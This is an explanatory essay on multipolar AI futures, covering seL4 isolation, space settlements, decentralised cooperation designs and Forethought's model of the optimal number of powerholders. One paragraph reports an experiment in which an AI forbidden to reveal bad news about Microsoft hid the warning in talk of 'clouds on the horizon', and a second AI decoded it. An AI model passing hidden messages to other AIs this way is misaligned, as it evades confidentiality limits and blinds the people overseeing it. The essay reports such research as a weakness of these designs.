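*Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives a small working example of strong defence from software. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, lets each program access only the parts of the machine it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one program gains little. Mathematicians can prove that the programs stay isolated, and systems built on seL4 withstood attacks in a test by the US agency DARPA.

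A proof of this sort holds however clever the attacker is, which is what a weaker agent would want. But it covers only the properties somebody thought to specify. It wouldn't stop an attacker who tricked a guard or poisoned the water. And if everyone relied on the same kernel, a mistake in the specification would expose them all at once, much as the CrowdStrike update did.

Distance is a cruder defence. A civilisation could send differently designed probes in different directions, so that the settlements they founded had different weaknesses and perhaps different values. If the settlements spread fast enough, some would never meet. That would make it more likely that something good survives somewhere, but it would do little for people who live in a bad settlement or stay on Earth.

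Space settlements also take a long time to set up. Until they can support and defend themselves, they depend on whoever controls the launches. Some imagined weapons would cross any distance, such as one that triggered vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### Designs without a centre

The Foresight Institute regards civilisation as a kind of superintelligence, because it combines the knowledge of billions of people who pursue different goals. The institute would rather extend the rules by which people already cooperate than build one AI with the right values. Its model is the US Constitution, which gives each office limited powers and sets institutions against one another. This makes government slower, but the institute accepts that to lower the risk of tyranny.

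*Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes several such designs. Under "comprehensive AI services", companies build many systems that each do a limited task, including building more systems, so nobody needs a general agent with plans of its own. Personal AIs could search for trading partners and negotiate on their owners' behalf. Encryption could let a hospital train a company's model on patient records without the company seeing the records or the hospital seeing the model, although the method is still too expensive for large systems.

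These designs deal best with dependence on a single company or machine, and are weaker against secret cooperation among the AIs. The Foresight Institute recounts an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad news about Microsoft that it was not allowed to reveal, but it could discuss the weather. When someone asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. People found the reply cryptic, but a second AI understood the warning.

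Voluntary cooperation also depends on every member being small compared with the rest combined. A member nearly as strong as all the others together could take what it wanted instead of trading for it. The designs therefore need either a limit on each member's size or an alliance ready to act before any member grows that strong.

The institute hopes that people will have something to trade even if AIs are better at everything. An AI that can make 100 maps or 100 songs an hour still gains by trading with a person who can make one map or five songs, because the person gives up fewer maps for each song. That argument is correct, but such trade doesn't guarantee the person a living. If the land that grows their food could power an AI that earns a thousand times as much, the AI's owner can outbid them for it. People would need secure property as well as the right to trade.

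### How many people should hold power

The number of powerful agents doesn't determine how many people's values shape the future. Ten AIs that each serve one dictator would represent far fewer people than a single AI that serves eight billion. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) asks how many people with different values should share power if the aim is a future close to the best possible one.

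One of its models has four kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to use most of their resources to fill the universe with flourishing lives. Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible. Easygoers care mostly about their own part of the galaxy and leave distant resources to the others. A single destroyer ruins everything. If there is no destroyer, the world achieves a share of possible value equal to the number of bodhisattvas divided by the total number of bodhisattvas and rivals.

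The table shows the average result if one powerholder in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival.

| Powerholders | No destroyers | One in a million is a destroyer | One in 10,000 is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% | 0.002% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% | practically 0 |

Adding people helps at first because a small group probably contains no bodhisattva. Once the group has one, each extra person adds little benefit and might be a destroyer. Forethought gives this risk less weight than the benefits because it thinks it fairly unlikely that one actor could ruin everything.

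Larger groups can also provide things that everyone values a little. If each person values a shared good a thousandth as much as a private one, contributing to it is worthwhile only when at least a thousand people contribute. Powerful people may also think more carefully about their values when equals disagree with them, a benefit that a dictator surrounded by flatterers loses. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from having tens or hundreds of powerholders instead of one.

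Combining these effects, Forethought estimates that the optimum is about 10,000 to a million powerholders. It considers this rough and probably too low, because the models leave out fairness and the kind of people who tend to seize power. The result also depends heavily on guesses, such as the share of people who are bodhisattvas, which could be anything from one in four to one in a million.

The models also assume that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people do. A group that seizes power together is likely to be much more alike, so a thousand officials of one party might add little to a committee of ten. Ten superintelligences that each served one founder would do badly too, averaging about 0.1% in the model. A singleton that answered to a million varied people could do far better, especially if it stopped any destroyers among them from acting, but only while it kept answering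 to them.
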